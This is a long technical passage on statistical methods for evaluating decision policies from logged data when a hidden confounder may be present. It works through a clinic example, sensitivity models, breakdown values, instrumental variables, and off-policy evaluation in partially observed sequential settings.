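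The choice of method affected which router was deployed. With 3,640 logs, the better method always certified a router, and average quality was 0.607. The other method almost never certified one, so the system fell back on a reference router with a quality of 0.305.

Weak exploration also increased the number of logs needed. When the logging system chose at random only 20% of the time, the better method needed 8,600 logs instead of 1,900. For p = 0.99, the requirement rose from 8,600 to 50,300. Adding candidates had a smaller effect. In a simulation with p = 0.90, going from 2 routers to 125 raised the requirement from 15,000 to 27,000. Splitting the data required 1.4 to 1.9 times as many logs as a comparable method that corrected for the search on the full sample.

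The researchers also checked a certificate against new data. They used 98,000 answers from seven configurations of openly available models to 14,000 mathematics problems, with a limit on the length of each answer. The certified upper bound on the share of answers exceeding the limit was 9.7% for the selected router, just inside the permitted 10%. On 2,000 fresh problems, 102 answers (5.1%) exceeded the limit.

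## Bounding the gain when a cause of the choices was not recorded

"Treat everyone" passes a test based only on the clinic's logs as easily in World B as in World A. An organisation that cannot rule out hidden confounding therefore needs a lower limit on the gain that also holds in worlds like B. When each case involves a single decision, an analyst can compute such a limit from the logs and an explicit assumption about how strongly hidden factors influenced the choices.

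### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds that require no assumption about the choices. The analyst fills in every outcome the logs cannot show, first with the lowest possible value and then the highest. In the clinic, this gives the range found earlier, −0.30 to +0.30, for the gain of "treat everyone" over current practice.

Such an interval always contains zero, because any set of logs is compatible with the action having made no difference to any patient's outcome. In that case every policy would have the same value, so the gain would be zero.

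With the behaviour policy as the baseline, a candidate affects only the patients whose treatment it would change, so the width of the bounds is the range of possible outcomes multiplied by the share of patients it affects. The width is 0.60 for "treat everyone" and would be 0.10 for a candidate that extended treatment to only 1,000 more patients. The interval always contains zero, because the worst possible outcome under the new action is no better than the logged one and the best is no worse. An organisation that required a positive lower limit from these bounds would therefore never change its policy.

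Kallus and Zhou call this approach highly conservative because it doesn't use the logged information about how recorded features influenced the choices. Assumptions about outcomes can narrow the bounds. For example, if the drug never prevents a recovery, at least half of the untreated patients would have recovered on it, and the gain is between 0 and +0.30. But that assumption rules out World B from the start. A more common approach is to assume a limit on how much hidden factors could have influenced the choices.

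### The marginal sensitivity model

This approach goes back to the dispute over smoking, which *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) recounts. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the association between smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered a year later that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which few people thought plausible. They had shown how strong hidden confounding would have to be to explain the association, but had not shown that there was none.

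The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, applies this reasoning to propensities. Let μ(a | x) be the propensity given the recorded features, which the analyst can estimate, and let μ(a | x, u) be the propensity given the hidden factors as well. The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. The model assumes that for every case

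1/Γ ≤ [ μ(a | x, u) / (1 − μ(a | x, u)) ] ÷ [ μ(a | x) / (1 − μ(a | x)) ] ≤ Γ.

The *sensitivity parameter* Γ is at least 1. At Γ = 1, hidden factors had no influence on the choice. At Γ = 2, they could have at most doubled or halved the odds of treatment. The clinic treated 40% of its patients, so the odds of treatment were 2/3. With Γ = 2, a particular patient's odds could have been between 1/3 and 4/3, which is a probability between 25% and 57%.

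Limits on the odds become limits on the weights. If w = 1/μ(a | x) is the inverse propensity that the analyst would normally use, the correct inverse propensity lies between

1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(w − 1).

Each treated patient in the clinic has a weight of 2.5 because they represent themselves and 1.5 untreated patients. Hidden confounding means that some treated patients should represent more untreated patients than others. The model lets this number range from 1.5/Γ to 1.5Γ.

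The model does not limit how strongly the hidden factors affect the outcome. The worst case can therefore involve a factor that predicts perfectly who would recover, which is one reason the bounds can be pessimistic. The limit the model does set, Γ, must hold for every patient. If clinicians never treated people with a certain unrecorded allergy, no finite Γ is correct, even if those people are too few to affect the results much. Kallus and Zhou also consider a variant that limits the total departure from the usual weights.

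### The lowest gain in the clinic

Let w₁ be the average correct weight of the treated patients who recovered, and w₀ that of the treated patients who did not. The first group makes up 24% of all patients and the second 16%. The value of "treat everyone" is then 0.24·w₁. The treated patients must together stand for the whole population, so 0.24·w₁ + 0.16·w₀ = 1, or, dividing by 0.4,

0.6·w₁ + 0.4·w₀ = 2.5.

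The analyst minimizes 0.24·w₁ subject to this equation, with both weights kept between 1 + 1.5/Γ and 1 + 1.5Γ. Reducing w₁ requires a larger w₀. For Γ up to 1.5, w₀ reaches its upper limit first, which gives w₁ = 3.5 − Γ and a lowest gain of 0.30 − 0.24Γ. For larger Γ, w₁ reaches its lower limit first, and the lowest gain is 0.36/Γ − 0.30.

| Γ | Permitted weights | Lowest gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
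| 1 | 2.50 | +0.060 | +0.060 |
| 1.1 | 2.36 to 2.65 | +0.036 | +0.082 |
| 1.2 | 2.25 to 2.80 | +0.012 | +0.100 |
| 1.25 | 2.20 to 2.88 | 0 | +0.108 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 to 3.25 | −0.060 | +0.140 |
| 2 | 1.75 to 4.00 | −0.120 | +0.180 |
| No limit | 1 or more | −0.300 | +0.300 |

The lowest gain reaches zero at Γ = 1.25. This is the *breakdown value*, the smallest Γ at which the data no longer support the conclusion that the candidate is better. Hidden factors that changed the odds of treatment by a quarter could remove the apparent gain of six percentage points. The organisation cannot learn the true Γ from the logs, so it has to judge from other knowledge whether hidden factors that strong are plausible.

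World B is the worst case at Γ = 2. Its clinicians treated 57% of the patients who would recover on the drug, the highest treatment probability that Γ = 2 allows, and the gain is −0.12. In the best case at the same Γ, 80% of the untreated patients would have recovered on the drug, and the gain is +0.18. The highest gain is positive in every row of the table, so the logs are never enough to conclude that "treat everyone" is worse than current practice. If the organisation thinks Γ could exceed 1.25, it should abstain.

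### Sharp bounds and unnecessary abstention

A bound is *sharp* if no tighter one follows from the same data and assumptions. The lowest gains in the table are sharp, because for each one there is a possible clinic that has that gain and would have produced exactly these logs.

Zhao and colleagues use a slightly looser calculation. They give each treated patient the most unfavourable permitted weight and divide the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights, without requiring the weights to add up to the whole population. In the clinic, the lowest gain becomes +0.007 at Γ = 1.2, zero near Γ = 1.23 and −0.006 at Γ = 1.25. At Γ = 2 it is −0.144, but the treated patients' weights then add up to 10,600 people, while the logs contain 10,000. Above a Γ of about 3.8, the result is lower than Manski's bound, which requires no assumptions about the choices.

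The difference between 1.23 and 1.25 would rarely affect a decision, but it can be much larger when the logs contain features that predict the outcome. Suppose the logs record that half of the 10,000 patients had mild cases and half had severe ones. The clinicians treated 2,000 of each, and 90% of the treated mild cases and 30% of the treated severe cases recovered, which leaves the overall totals unchanged. The analyst can then apply the limits within each group. At Γ = 1.5, at most 15% of the untreated mild cases would have failed to recover on the drug (1.5 times the 10% seen among the treated), and at least 20% of the untreated severe cases would have recovered (30% divided by 1.5). The lowest gain rises from −0.06 to +0.015, and the breakdown value rises from 1.25 to 1.73.

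This information does not improve the looser bound, so its lowest gain still reaches zero near Γ = 1.23. At Γ = 1.5, the looser method allows the treated severe cases to stand for 5,750 patients, although only 5,000 patients had severe cases. With the same data and the same assumption, an organisation that considered a Γ of 1.5 possible would keep its current policy if it used the looser bound and adopt the candidate if it used the sharp one.

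Dorn and Guo (2021) show in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that the excess width has no upper limit. In their example, a fair coin decides treatment, and the outcome equals a recorded feature plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. At Γ = 2, the average outcome under treatment lies within 0.27 of zero, however much the feature varies. The looser interval widens as the feature varies more, and extends at least 2.7 on either side of zero when the feature has a standard deviation of 10.

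Dorn and Guo's remedy adds one constraint to the calculation. The analyst predicts a certain quantile of the outcome from the recorded features, then requires the weighted treated cases to have the same average prediction as the whole population. They prove that this single constraint captures everything the data imply about the bound. If the quantile model is wrong, the bounds are still valid in large samples but wider than necessary.

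They applied both methods to a 1978 survey of 668 American craftsmen and labourers. By the standard estimate, union membership raised the logarithm of wages by 0.23, with a 90% interval of 0.18 to 0.27. Many economists suspect such estimates are too high, because skilled workers are more likely both to get union jobs and to earn well. At Γ = 2, the sharp method's interval, including sampling error, still excluded zero, but the looser interval did not.

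### An efficient estimator

With many features or several possible actions, the analyst cannot solve the problem group by group and needs statistical models. A closed formula makes this practical. For cases with features x, the lowest average outcome of action a is

μ(a | x) · m + (1 − μ(a | x)) · m_Γ,

where m is the average outcome of the logged cases that received a. To obtain m_Γ, the analyst recalculates that average, counting the lowest 1/(1 + Γ) of the outcomes Γ times each and the others 1/Γ times each. At Γ = 2, the worst third counts double and the rest counts half. In the clinic without the severity data, the worst third of the treated patients all failed to recover, and the 60% who recovered count half. That gives m_Γ = 0.30, the recovery rate of World B's untreated patients had they received the drug, and a lowest value of 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.42.

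Hess and colleagues show that averaging this quantity over the actions the candidate would take gives a sharp bound on its value, for any number of distinct actions. Inserting estimated propensities and quantiles directly into the formula would carry the errors of those models into the result, so their estimator adds a correction calculated from the logged outcomes. This is similar to combining predictions with weighted prediction errors when there is no hidden confounding. In large samples, the estimator has the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve without further assumptions. The theorem requires outcomes with a continuous density near the relevant quantile, which rules out recovery scored as 0 or 1. The bound is still valid for such outcomes, and an analyst can calculate it directly, as above.

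Hess and colleagues also give a finite-sample guarantee. Converted from losses to rewards, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the value of every policy in the class is at least its estimated lower bound minus

2C · [ R + 2.5 · √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ) ], with C = 2B(1 + 1/Γ + Γ).

Here B is the largest absolute value an outcome can take, n is the number of cases, and R measures the flexibility of the class of policies. With 10,000 cases, B = 1, Γ = 1.2 and δ = 5%, the deduction is about 0.41 even if R is zero. Rescoring outcomes to run from −0.5 to 0.5 would halve it. Both figures are far larger than the gain in the clinic. The deduction doubles when the policy is compared with a baseline. Hess and colleagues write that a favourable estimate of the bound guarantees improvement over the baseline, but their theorem supports this only if the estimate is still favourable after the deduction.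 In practice, an organisation would need an ordinary confidence limit for the bound.

The researchers tested the estimator by using it to learn policies from simulated data with one recorded feature and one hidden factor. They gave it the correct Γ and measured the improvement over choosing treatments at random, averaged over ten runs.

| True Γ | Weighting, confounding ignored | Predictions and weights, confounding ignored | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
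|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Allowing for confounding reduced the improvement when confounding was mild, but the methods that ignored it hardly improved on chance when it was strong. In another simulation with a true Γ of 7, the researchers varied the assumed Γ from 1 to 100. Even at 100, their method did clearly better than ignoring confounding, whereas Kallus and Zhou's policy returned to the baseline as the assumed Γ rose.

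They also used the International Stroke Trial, which had randomised patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. Their method produced the policy with the longest estimated survival and did best at Γ = 24. But if the four groups were about equal in size and about half the patients had above-average pressure, the deletions correspond to a true Γ of only about 2, so the best-performing setting did not measure the actual confounding.

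A third test used simulated outcomes for infants in a trial of home visits. The new method improved on random choice by 2.4 to 3.1 points, depending on Γ, compared with 2.2 for the better of the methods that ignored confounding. But it gained 2.4 points even at Γ = 1, where it makes no allowance for confounding, so some of its advantage may come from something other than that allowance. The difference between the two methods at Γ = 1 was smaller than the reported variation between runs.

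### Adding sampling error

The bounds in the clinic's table don't account for sampling error in the logged recovery rates, which are estimates. At Γ = 1.2, the lowest gain is 0.012 with a standard error of 0.0068, so its one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.012 − 1.645 × 0.0068, or about +0.001. At Γ = 1.1, the limit is +0.025. Including sampling error lowers the breakdown value from 1.25 to about 1.20. Data from a million patients would raise it to about 1.245, but no number of patients would raise it above 1.25.

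For more complicated bounds, Zhao and colleagues recommend a bootstrap:

1. Draw a random sample of 10,000 records from the 10,000 in the logs, with replacement.
2. Estimate the propensities again and recompute the lower and upper bounds at the chosen Γ.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. For a 95% interval, take the 2.5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 97.5th percentile of the upper bounds.

In large samples, the resulting interval contains the entire range of possible values at least 95% of the time. If Γ is large enough, that range includes the true value, so the interval contains the true value at least as often. An organisation that only wants to know whether the gain is positive can check whether the 5th percentile of the lower bounds for the gain is above zero. A candidate policy found by searching the logs still needs separate test records or a correction for the search.

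Sharper bounds leave less room for errors in this step. In Dorn and Guo's simulations with 500 cases, the nominal 90% interval from one version of their method contained the full range in only 85% of runs, even though its quantile model was correct. The interval from a version that used random forests contained the range in 95.5% of runs, and the interval from the looser method did so in every run. With a small dataset, a sharp bound just above zero is therefore weaker evidence than its nominal confidence level suggests.

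### Bounding the difference between two policies

When the baseline is not the behaviour policy, the values of both policies are uncertain. Bounding each value separately and then subtracting the bounds can waste much of the information in the logs.

Suppose the clinic wants to compare "treat everyone" with "treat only severe cases", and the logs show that 80% of the untreated mild cases and 20% of the untreated severe cases recovered. Both policies treat every severe case, so the 3,000 severe patients whom the clinicians left untreated contribute the same unknown number of recoveries to each policy, and these recoveries cancel in the comparison. If we instead bound each policy separately, we calculate the smallest possible gain as if these patients responded as badly as possible to the drug under "treat everyone" and as well as possible to the same drug under "treat only severe cases".

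At Γ = 1.5, "treat everyone" is worth at least 0.555 and the baseline at most 0.608, so bounding the two values separately gives a lower bound of −0.053 on the gain. Bounding the difference directly involves only the mild cases and gives a lower bound of +0.022. With no limit on Γ, the interval for the gain is 1.10 wide using separate bounds and 0.50 wide using the direct bound.

Hess and colleagues' formula for the gain over a general baseline bounds each policy's value separately and subtracts the bounds. The result is valid but can lead to unnecessary abstention when the two policies often agree. Jin and colleagues bound the difference directly when the baseline is "treat nobody". For each patient the candidate policy would treat, they subtract the highest average outcome without treatment from the lowest average outcome with it. Patients neither policy treats contribute nothing. Dorn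 and Guo prove that the two extremes can occur together under the marginal sensitivity model, so this bound is sharp.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, apply the same idea to measures such as accuracy and error rates, which can be uncertain even for the behaviour policy. A hospital may learn whether a patient needed a care programme only if it enrolled that patient, so it cannot tell how many patients it was right to turn away. When the old and new policies are compared on accuracy, the uncertainty about patients whom both would turn away cancels. Guerdan and colleagues prove that bounding the difference directly narrows the interval by at least an amount proportional to this uncertainty. It does not help with positive predictive value, the share of selected patients who needed the programme, because that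 measure does not involve the patients turned away.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on about 48,000 records from a programme for high-risk patients, using a synthetic version of the data to protect privacy. Physicians had made the enrolment decisions with the help of an algorithm's risk score, while the proposed policy would have relied on the score alone. The researchers compared the two policies on negative predictive value, the share of patients turned away who did not need the programme. Bounding the difference directly indicated that the algorithm alone would do worse in every group except white patients under 65. Bounding each policy separately gave intervals for the difference that included zero in every group except patients aged 65 and over. The researchers caution that this is not a conclusive assessment of the real policies, but it does show that direct bounds can support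 rejecting a candidate policy when separate bounds cannot determine which policy is better.

### What an instrumental variable adds

An *instrumental variable* is a recorded factor that influenced which action people took but has no other connection with the outcome. It can narrow the bounds even if hidden confounding could be arbitrarily strong.

Suppose that a rota assigned half of the clinic's patients to each of two clinicians. The first treated 60% of her patients and the second treated 20%. In both groups, 60% of the treated and 50% of the untreated patients recovered, as in the clinic as a whole, so 56% of the first clinician's patients recovered, compared with 52% of the second's. If the rota gave them similar patients and they differed only in how they prescribed the drug, prescribing as the first clinician did for all patients would raise the recovery rate from 54% to 56%. This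 is a gain of 0.02, with a lower limit of about +0.012 after allowing for sampling error. The limit holds however strongly unrecorded bedside observations influenced each clinician's choices.

"Treat everyone" would treat a larger share of patients than either clinician did. The first clinician left 40% of her patients untreated, and nobody knows how they would have responded to the drug. If n is the share of them who would have recovered on it, the gain over current practice is 0.02 + 0.40 × (n − 0.50), which lies between −0.18 and +0.22. This interval is a third narrower than Manski's but still contains zero.

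Analysts often also assume that the first clinician would have treated every patient whom the second would have treated. The instrument then identifies the drug's average effect on the *compliers*, the 40% of patients whom the first clinician would treat and the second would not. Dividing the difference in recovery, 0.04, by 0.40 gives an effect of 0.10. Jin and colleagues point out two limitations for policy learning. An organisation cannot tell in advance which new patients are compliers, and a different instrument would define a different group.

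The assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through the action generally cannot be tested. If the first clinician also monitored her patients more closely, and this alone raised recovery by four percentage points, the drug might have had no average effect on the compliers. A random rota makes the two groups of patients comparable but does not rule this out. The logs can sometimes show that an instrument is invalid, for instance when the intervals implied by the two clinicians' records do not overlap, but they cannot prove that it is valid. Jin and colleagues note that credible instruments are hard to find, and present sensitivity analysis as a complement to them. Guerdan and colleagues' method can use either approach, but they relied on the sensitivity model in the hospital study because the data did not identify the physicians.

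*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* combines instruments with two other kinds of recorded variable. *Proxies* reflect the hidden factor, and *negative controls* are affected by it but have no direct causal link to the action or the outcome. Together, these variables identify a policy's value as a single number under suitable conditions, including completeness, which roughly means that the proxies vary enough with the hidden factor to reveal its influence. In the clinic, a nurse's routine frailty score might serve as a proxy for what the clinicians saw at the bedside. If the score missed the signs that led them to withhold the drug, the estimate could be wrong even if it was precise.

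## Bounds for sequences of decisions and hidden states

Many policies act on the same case repeatedly, as when a doctor adjusts a drug at each visit or a dialogue system chooses a reply at each turn. Part of the situation, such as the true progress of a disease, usually stays hidden. The standard model for this is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which a hidden state changes in response to the actions and the decision-maker sees only signals of it.

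A hidden state does not by itself confound the logs. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (Zhang and Jiang, 2025) calls a POMDP unconfounded if the behaviour policy depended only on what the log records. A software agent that chose its actions from the recorded history, with known probabilities, satisfies this condition. Its logs identify the candidate's value exactly if they cover the candidate's actions, though estimating that value accurately may take an enormous number of logs. If clinicians reacted to unrecorded symptoms, the logs are confounded, as in World B, and determine only an interval for the value.

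### How weights multiply

An *episode* is one complete sequence, such as all of a patient's visits, and the *horizon* H is the number of decisions in it. The importance weight of an episode is the product of the weights at each step.

Suppose the clinic sees each patient H times and treats 40% of patients at every visit, whatever happened before. The candidate policy treats everyone at every visit. A patient treated at all H visits has a weight of 2.5^H, and a patient who missed even one treatment has a weight of zero. With five visits, about 102 of the 10,000 patients have nonzero weight, about 98 each. With ten visits, only about one patient does, with a weight of about 9,500.

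Analysts can avoid this growth if the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next, because they then only need to compare how often each policy would reach each state and take each action there. With a hidden state, they need another way to shorten the history. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (2021) applies weights only to the most recent actions, which works if the influence of earlier ones fades quickly. The error shrinks more slowly than usual as the record gets longer, but the paper proves that no method can achieve a better rate in general under the same assumptions. *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (2022) uses observations from before and after each decision in place of the hidden state. This removes the explicit exponential dependence on the horizon, but there can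 still be exponential growth with the number of future observations the method uses.

### The curse of memory

These methods work best when the candidate policy reacts only to its current observation. *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (2024) extends them to candidates with memory and finds that coverage deteriorates quickly as the memory holds more information, which it calls the *curse of memory*. For example, a candidate that remembers ten yes-or-no observations has 1,024 possible memory states, and the logs have to cover all those that matter.

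*Model-free* methods check what the candidate policy would do only in histories that appear in the logs. Zhang and Jiang prove that no such method can evaluate every candidate that has a memory if the number of episodes grows only polynomially with the horizon and the usual coverage measures. This holds even if the behaviour policy has no memory and each observation is informative about the hidden state.

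A *model-based* method fits a model of the hidden process and simulates the candidate in it, so it can also examine histories that never occurred. Zhang and Jiang prove that polynomially many episodes are enough if the analyst's class of models contains the true process and either the behaviour policy has no memory or each single observation is informative about the state. They conjectured that the problem becomes intractable when the behaviour policy has memory and only a longer run of observations reveals the state.

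*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves this with a small example. An agent moves along a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each step it can continue in its lane or pass through a gate that puts it in lane 0 or lane 1. The only unknown is which lane it enters if it continues at the first step. At the end it earns a reward with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1. The candidate policy always continues, so its value is either 1/4 or 3/4.

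Any gate erases the effect of the first step, so an episode is informative only if the agent continued every time. The behaviour policy tends to repeat its last choice, so the probability of such an episode is (1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2). The usual coverage checks pass, because every action always has a probability of at least 1/6 and the agent spends at least a third of its time in each lane. Yet to be right 90% of the time, the best possible method needs 43 episodes when H is 4 and 143,982 when H is 24, which in both cases include about six informative episodes on average. Seven episodes with the candidate in control would be enough at any horizon.

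### How many episodes a certificate needs

*The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) determines how many episodes an organisation's own decision requires, which worst-case examples do not show. The theory applies to logs with known action probabilities and assumes a finite set of possible episodes and total rewards within a known range.

The null hypothesis contains every environment in which the candidate is no better than the behaviour policy. These environments can have hidden states and any amount of memory, and can differ from the real one in histories that do not appear in the logs. The analyst knows the behaviour policy's action probabilities, so these are the same in every environment. A test is sound if it approves the candidate with probability at most δ in each of these environments.

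The *certification exponent* K* measures how much the nearest null environment differs from the real one. It is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of the real logs to a distribution in the null hypothesis. This divergence is the average, over real episodes, of an episode's log-likelihood under the true distribution minus its log-likelihood under the null one.

Suppose a test approves a good candidate after n episodes on average. Wang proves that the same test would approve the candidate in the nearest null environment with probability at least exp(−n · K*). Soundness requires this probability to be at most δ, so

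n ≥ log(1/δ) / K*.

The original clinic makes one decision per patient. In its nearest null environment, 54% of patients recover with or without treatment. If the clinic knew its propensity of 0.4, K* would be 0.00485, and a sound test at δ = 5% would need at least 620 patients on average.

The earlier betting test, which built a confidence sequence from a gambler's wealth, typically needed about 1,400 patients. It ignored every patient who did not recover. A better gambler also places a fair bet on whether the next patient will receive treatment, at odds set by the known 40% treatment rate. The best combination of bets multiplies the wealth by 1.11 for a treated patient who recovers, 0.87 for a treated patient who does not, 0.93 for an untreated patient who recovers, and 1.09 for an untreated patient who does not. The wealth then typically reaches 20 after about 620 patients. This gambler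 must know the recovery rates in advance. Wang's algorithm instead estimates the quantities it needs from past episodes, and its average stopping time approaches the limit as δ becomes small.

If the behaviour policy gives every action a positive probability, K* can fall into three ranges:

- **K* = 0.** The candidate is not better, and a sound test approves it with probability at most δ, however many episodes arrive.
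- **K* positive and finite.** Certification is possible, and the number of episodes grows with log(1/δ).
- **K* infinite.** Some logged episodes could not occur in any environment where the candidate fails to improve. Suppose one of two actions can never earn a reward and the candidate always takes the other. One logged reward is then enough to prove the candidate better, at any δ.

The choice of off-policy estimator does not change K*. For example, combining importance weights with outcome predictions adds a term to the estimated gain. Because the action probabilities are known, this term averages zero in every environment, so it does not change the set of null environments or their distance from the truth. A good estimator can bring a test's exponent closer to K*, but only new data or further assumptions can change K*. Most tests reduce each episode to a single number, and the exponent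 of such a test is no higher than K* and often much lower.

### Results on memory tasks and the Tiger problem

When the reward comes only at the end, K* is at most about the probability that the candidate could have produced the entire logged sequence of actions, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the two policies' values. In the clinic with repeated visits, if the values are 0.60 and 0.54 as before, a sound test at δ = 5% needs an average of at least 2,700 patients with five visits and 270,000 with ten.

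This ceiling also reproduces the exponential growth in Jajoo's corridor. In a related construction from *Revealing After Overwriting* (2026), each extra step cuts the probability of an informative episode to a quarter and quadruples the minimum number of episodes.

Wang tested the theory on a simple memory task. One episode in ten begins with a cue. In the several intermediate steps that follow, the behaviour policy picks one of two actions at random, while the candidate always picks the same one. At the end, a safe action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and a risky action gives a reward of 1 only if the cue appeared. The candidate takes the risky action only if it observed the cue.

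The second test was the Tiger problem, a standard POMDP in which a player chooses between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The player can first listen, which lowers the reward by 0.05 and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. The candidate policy listens until one door has been indicated two more times than the other.

| Problem | Least possible average number of episodes | Exact test, median | Betting on the weighted gain alone, median |
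|---|---|---|---|
| Memory task, no intermediate steps | 25 | 31 | 52 |
| Memory task, 1 intermediate step | 60 | 76 | 182 |
| Memory task, 2 intermediate steps | 151 | 200 | 442 |
| Tiger, horizon 3 | 190 | 215 | 876 |
| Tiger, horizon 4 | 221 | 304 | 1,123 |
| Tiger, horizon 5 | 480 | 725 | 2,191 |

All figures are for δ = 0.1%. In the memory task, each extra step multiplied the minimum by about 2.5. Reducing the rewarding action's probability in the logs from 0.2 to 0.001 only lowered K* from 0.276 to 0.190. The probability of logging the whole sequence therefore matters far more than the probability of any one action.

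The exact test becomes slow as the number of possible episodes grows. On Tiger with six or more steps, a single run did not finish in 15 minutes. For large problems, Wang offers a faster test that is still sound. On a different memory task with 40 intermediate steps and an advantage of 0.02, the faster test certified the candidate in 60% of runs, with a median of about 55,000 episodes.

An analyst who assumes that the intermediate actions have no effect can ignore them. Ignoring them raised K* in the original memory task by a factor of 2.4 with one intermediate step and 13 with three. But in an environment that violated the assumption, the resulting test in every run approved a candidate that was no improvement.

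### Actions the behaviour policy never takes

Wang proves that if a candidate takes actions the behaviour policy never takes, it can be certified only if its gain is still positive when each of those actions yields the worst possible reward. In the version of the one-visit clinic where nobody over 80 received treatment, the worst-case gain with 500 patients over 80 is +0.03, so "treat everyone" can be certified with enough logs. With 1,000 such patients, the worst-case gain is 0.90 × 0.60 − 0.54 = 0, and no number of logs is enough.

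In 40 random problems with missing actions, certification was impossible in 26. The candidate was in fact better in 18 of those.

These guarantees require known action probabilities. Wang leaves behaviour policies with unknown probabilities to future work.

### Hidden confounding at every step

Namkoong and colleagues, in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show how small biases accumulate with an example in which treatment has no effect. Half of the patients always recover and the other half never do. Clinicians sense the difference and treat the first half with probability 55% at each step and the second half with probability 45%. Of the patients treated at any given step, 55% recover. Of those treated at all ten steps, 88% recover, compared with 12% of those never treated. Even with unlimited logs, an analyst would conclude that the treatment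 works extremely well.

The bounds also widen as the number of visits grows. In the clinic with repeated visits, the marginal sensitivity model at Γ = 1.2 allows the correct weight at each visit to be between 0.9 and 1.12 times the usual 2.5. Over ten visits, the product of the weights can be between 0.35 and 3.1 times its usual value.

The correct weights must still add up to the whole population at each visit, which gives a simple way to compute the sharp lower bound. Start with v = 0.60, the recovery rate among patients treated every time. For each visit, replace v by the larger of

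0.9v and 1 − 1.12(1 − v).

The first expression gives the recoveries the smallest permitted weight, and the second gives the failures the largest. A similar calculation gives the upper bound. If current practice is still worth 0.54, the results are:

| Visits | Lowest value at Γ = 1.2 | Highest value at Γ = 1.2 | Breakdown value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.640 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.676 | 1.12 |
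| 5 | 0.363 | 0.764 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.214 | 0.861 | 1.02 |

With ten visits, hidden factors that shift the odds of treatment by 2% each time could explain the entire apparent gain, and few organisations could rule out factors that small. The table does not include sampling error, which would be severe when only one patient in 10,000 received every treatment.

### Confounding confined to one decision

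Namkoong and colleagues obtain useful bounds by assuming that hidden factors influenced only one decision and that the analyst knows which one. This assumption can be realistic when an expert makes an initial judgement and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. In the clinic, if only the first visit were confounded, the breakdown value would remain 1.25 for any number of visits.

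Their method weights every decision except the confounded one in the usual way. At the confounded decision, it uses the logged outcomes directly for patients who received the action being evaluated and predicts outcomes for the rest. The predictions come from a regression that penalises an error Γ times as heavily when the outcome falls below the prediction as when it exceeds it, which pulls the predictions down to a worst-case average. The analyst fits one such regression for each available action, whereas bounding every possible sequence of actions separately would require a number of regressions that grows exponentially with the horizon.

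Their Γ limits the ratio between the odds of an action under any two values of the hidden factor. In the marginal sensitivity model, Γ limits the ratio between the odds under each value and the odds given the recorded features alone. This allows a ratio of up to Γ² between two values, so the two Γs are not directly comparable.

The method was tested on two simulated healthcare problems, one of which was the treatment of sepsis in intensive care, with up to five decisions per patient. The policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. Unrecorded conditions influenced that first choice, with a true Γ of 5, and later choices depended only on recorded data. The conclusion that immediate antibiotics are better held up to Γ = 5.6. Under a simpler bound, which multiplies or divides the whole weight by Γ, it no longer held at Γ = 1.75. An organisation that knew the true Γ would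 have abstained with the simpler bound and adopted the better policy with the new one, though by a small margin.

The other problem concerned children with autism who speak very little. An adaptive policy began with language therapy and added a speech-generating device after 12 weeks for children who responded slowly. The alternative used the device throughout. Clinicians' unrecorded impressions influenced who received the device at week 12, with a true Γ of 2. In one version of the simulation, the adaptive policy was worse, but the standard estimate made it look better. The lower bound at Γ = 2 correctly showed that confounding could explain this apparent advantage. In another version, the adaptive policy was better, and the method supported that conclusion up to Γ = 4.2. When the data had no confounding, the conclusion held up to Γ = 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the simpler bound.

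An analyst can use these bounds to make a deployment decision after adding sampling error, provided the confounding was confined to the chosen step. Namkoong and colleagues found that poor coverage became a problem beyond about ten steps. Allowing even a few confounded decisions leads to an optimisation problem that their technique cannot solve.

### Bounds for an unlimited horizon

Some processes, such as managing a chronic disease or a warehouse, have no natural end. For these, Kallus and Zhou's *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* bounds a candidate policy's long-run average reward without multiplying weights over time.

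They work with the ratio w(s), the share of time the candidate would spend in recorded state s divided by the share the behaviour policy spent there. The reward depends only on the recorded state, so the candidate's value is the average of w(s) times the reward in the logs. The ratios have to be consistent with the way the process moves between states. For every state k,

E[ π(a | s) · w(s) / μ(a | s, u) | next state = k ] = w(k),

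where u is the hidden factor. The analyst does not know μ(a | s, u), but the marginal sensitivity model limits it. The method searches through all the permitted values for the lowest and highest average reward. The resulting interval is sharp.

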